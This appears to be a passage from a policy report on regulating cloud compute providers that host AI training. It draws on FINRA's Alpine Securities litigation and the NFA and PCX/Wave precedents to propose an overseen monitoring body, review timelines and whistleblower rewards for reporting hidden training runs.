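Critics object that FINRA has too much power for a private company. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* points out that FINRA investigates firms, prosecutes them and judges their cases. Courts have responded to this objection in a lawsuit by the broker Alpine Securities.

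In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. A FINRA panel ruled against the firm in March 2022 and ordered it to stop these practices and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster procedure to expel Alpine, saying the firm had violated the order more than 35,000 times. Alpine had already sued, arguing that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional.

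In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies. One judge wanted to go further, arguing that FINRA's investigations and prosecutions are executive power, which only properly accountable officials may use, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire*.

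FINRA changed its rules to require SEC review before a fast-track expulsion takes effect. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025, after the Justice Department opposed a hearing and called the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" at that stage (quoted in Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025).

On 23 April 2026 a federal judge dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Alpine's claim to a jury trial would have to go directly to an appeals court. That claim became more important in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that some civil penalties require a jury trial. Shumaker describes a newer lawsuit, *Boustead*, that challenges FINRA's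 whole disciplinary system.

FINRA has so far survived mainly because a government agency can overrule it. A private body for cloud providers would need the same kind of supervision. The body could order a short restriction on its own, but an agency should review any decision to shut a developer out of every American cloud before it takes effect.

The review would have to be fast, because a developer can finish a large training run in 90 days. Alpine's dispute with FINRA had lasted about seven years by the 2026 ruling. The body could, for example, freeze a customer's chips for 14 days, and the agency would have to confirm, change or cancel the freeze within that time. The customer would then get an official decision before losing access for good, but couldn't bypass the body by appealing until the training run was over.

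#### A regulator that never ran a market

The National Futures Association (NFA) began work in 1982 as the self-regulatory organisation for the American derivatives industry. It is a private non-profit body that many firms must join to do business. The SEC lists it among the few self-regulatory organisations that don't run a market. The NFA therefore has no trading business to protect when it disciplines a member, and it never had to separate from a market as the NASD did from Nasdaq.

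It depends on membership dues and fees, so its structure removes only part of the conflict of interest, but it is a better model for a new cloud body than the NASD was. A trade association of cloud providers might offer to do the monitoring. It would already have staff and technical knowledge, but it would also exist to promote its members' business. A government that starts from nothing can avoid that problem by creating a body whose only purpose is monitoring.

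### When the provider and the developer are partners or the same firm

Google trains AI models in its own data centres, and Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Heim and colleagues warn that such arrangements create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both sides profit from rapid progress in AI. If the provider and the developer are the same company, it can report falsely without colluding with anyone, because it is both of the regulator's sources.

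Billing records are the most reliable evidence of chip use, because a provider has to bill outside customers accurately to get paid. But it may never bill its own AI division. A regulator should therefore require the company to record its internal use of chips exactly as it would for a paying customer.

Heim and colleagues offer several remedies, which work better for partners than for a single firm.

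**More outside scrutiny.** An inspector can compare a company's records with information the company doesn't control. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 38,200 of them can draw almost 27 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. The electricity supplier's readings would show that power use, and a chip registry would show how many chips the company owned. Neither source would show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one, so the inspector would also need the company's network and chip records. This remedy works for both partners and single firms, but only if inspectors can enter the data centres and read the raw logs.

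A **whistleblower scheme** could reward employees for reporting training runs that their company has hidden from the government. Engineers usually know when their company is training a large model, but they may own shares in the company, and reporting it could end their careers. If the fine for hiding a training run were $100 million and the law gave 10 per cent to the employee who reported it, she would receive $10 million, enough to outweigh the loss for most people. But she might not know whether the company had told the government. If the government published a list of the training runs companies had reported, without technical details, employees could notice that one was missing.

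Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could lose its operating licence or its access to advanced chips if it broke the rules. A government is unlikely to close a cloud that hospitals and banks use. Denying new chips is a more believable threat to a company that buys them from Nvidia, but it is weaker against Google, which designs its own. Google would find it harder to avoid a limit on starting new large training runs.

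**Independence between provider and customer.** Limits on ownership could weaken Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, but Google owns both its cloud business and its AI division. A government would have to make Google sell one of them, and competition law is a slow and uncertain way to do that because it addresses harm to competition, not unreported training runs. A sale also wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. The AI company would probably remain one of the cloud provider's largest customers, so the provider would still have the usual reasons to be lenient with it.

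Stock market regulation suggests a cheaper solution. In 2001 the exchange PCX proposed to use an electronic trading system, ArcaEx, which owned a broker, Wave. The exchange would then have to police a broker in its own corporate family. The SEC feared that Wave might get better information or faster trading than other brokers. It approved the arrangement but barred PCX from being the main examiner of Wave, which was also a member of the NASD. PCX also had to file the rules and fees for Wave's order-routing service with the SEC, and the service couldn't discriminate unfairly between users.

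A government could treat cloud companies the same way. Google could keep both businesses, but an outside body would examine its AI division's use of chips. Google would also have to file the terms on which that division gets its chips, so the regulator could compare them with what rival developers pay and how long they wait. The PCX precedent shows that a regulator can take away a company's power to judge its own affiliate without breaking up the company, though it doesn't prove that this design works.

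The job can then depend on how close the customer is to the provider:

| Customer | What the provider does | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| Small customers | Checks them and decides what to do | Audit and test a sample |
| Large independent developers | Checks them, sends automatic reports and can restrict them temporarily | Receive the reports and review long suspensions |
| Developers in which the provider has a financial stake | Hands over records and carries out decisions | Investigate and decide |
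| The provider's own AI division | Records its use as it would a paying customer's | Inspect the data centres, investigate and decide |

In every row, the provider should keep the power to act in an emergency, because it may need to stop an attack on its network within minutes. If it uses that power against a rival, the outside body should review the decision within days.

A government can build this in stages. Only a few companies train advanced models on their own machines or hold large stakes in developers that rent from them, so a few dozen inspectors could start with them. Checks on small customers can wait, since the provider has the least reason to protect those customers.
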